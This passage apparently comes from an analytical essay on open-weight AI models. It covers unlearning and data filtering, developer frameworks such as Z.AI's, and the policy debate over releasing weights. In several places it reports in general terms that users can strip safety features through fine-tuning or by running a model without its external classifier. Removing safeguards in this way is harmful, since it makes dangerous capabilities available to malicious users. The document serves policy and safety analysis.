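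They support this mostly by reasoning, and some of their examples are speculative, such as a model that finds new chemical routes after losing the old ones. The severity of the problem must also vary by subject, and the effect of missing data can differ even within one field. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter protein model without viral proteins, its predictions about mutations clearly worsened for one viral family, the retroviruses, but hardly changed for some others.

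The gpt-oss experiments suggest that the concern is still real for general-purpose models. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. Deleting a fact from a model's weights removes less capability if the model can look the fact up and reason about it. Even perfect removal would therefore support the capability premise only where the dangerous step requires specific information that is hard both to infer and to find. Better reasoning and search tools will probably leave fewer such cases.

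### Developers and official guidance in late 2026

Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, accepts that safeguards in published weights are weak. In the framework it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues state that malicious users can remove a model's safety features and that ordinary fine-tuning can erode them by accident. If the developer later fixes a flaw, people with copies of the model get the fix only if they choose to install it. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should trigger extra precautions at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer has few controls left after release.

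This is a sensible response to the evidence on tampering, but it is not yet a usable rule because, as Tse and colleagues note, nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They also point out that misuse is limited by the substantial computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open models. The risk from those models therefore lies mainly with well-resourced groups. This limit is much weaker for the small models used in most unlearning experiments, which fit on a single graphics processor.

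Some developers put protection outside the model. The Next Web reports that Z.AI can guard its own hosted service, and that Mistral has released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier that checks text and images against written rules. A business that wants to run an open model responsibly can use such a classifier, but an attacker will run the model without it.

Developers cite data filtering more readily than any other safeguard built into the weights. Maiwald and colleagues say it is widely used in production language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes used it to justify open release, and calls it one of the most promising safeguards but not necessarily durable. That justification is reasonable if the developer also shows that the filtered-out data is hard to obtain.

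Official reports treat reliable unlearning as still to be developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists it among the priorities for open weights, along with tools for tracing harmful models in circulation and tests of worst-case misuse that include deliberate retraining. OpenAI ran similar retraining tests on gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses safety cases and marginal risk as ways of judging a release, and cites the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a framework for allocating responsibility for managing risks. It also notes that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, was judging its own company's model.

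### Openness and restriction

The arguments for publishing weights do not depend on the safeguards being strong. Tse and colleagues emphasise that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and do safety research that would otherwise be impossible. For example, Łucki and colleagues could show what the unlearning method RMU had failed to remove only because they could download the model. Open weights also let organisations keep sensitive data on their own premises, adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and run security tools without depending on a few suppliers.

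Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, defends open weights on strategic grounds. He notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and argues that an American ban would leave the field to them without making dangerous models unavailable. He wants the US government to pay developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set performance and safety standards, and to build on its existing Genesis Open Models Initiative. He also argues that American researchers could develop ways to remove dangerous capabilities and add guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. Given the record of unlearning so far, that is still a research goal, and planning releases around it would be risky.

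The case for restriction starts from the fact that a release cannot be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a path between fully open and fully closed models, but warns that existing governance is not equipped for systems that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass. Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (2026) is concerned with the spread of open models to malicious non-state groups, and finds that policy has not kept pace. A mistaken restriction wastes time and forgoes useful applications, but a later release can correct it, whereas a mistaken release is permanent. This difference is a good reason to demand stronger evidence as models become more capable, though it doesn't show where to set the limit.

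Much of the practical disagreement is about what restricting weights would achieve. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK institute's estimate that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If one developer withholds its weights while others keep publishing at that pace, it delays open access to such capabilities by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all if a rival's open model is already as good. A delay of a few months could be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. It would probably matter less in biology, because vaccines and controls on laboratory materials take longer to put in place than a software patch.
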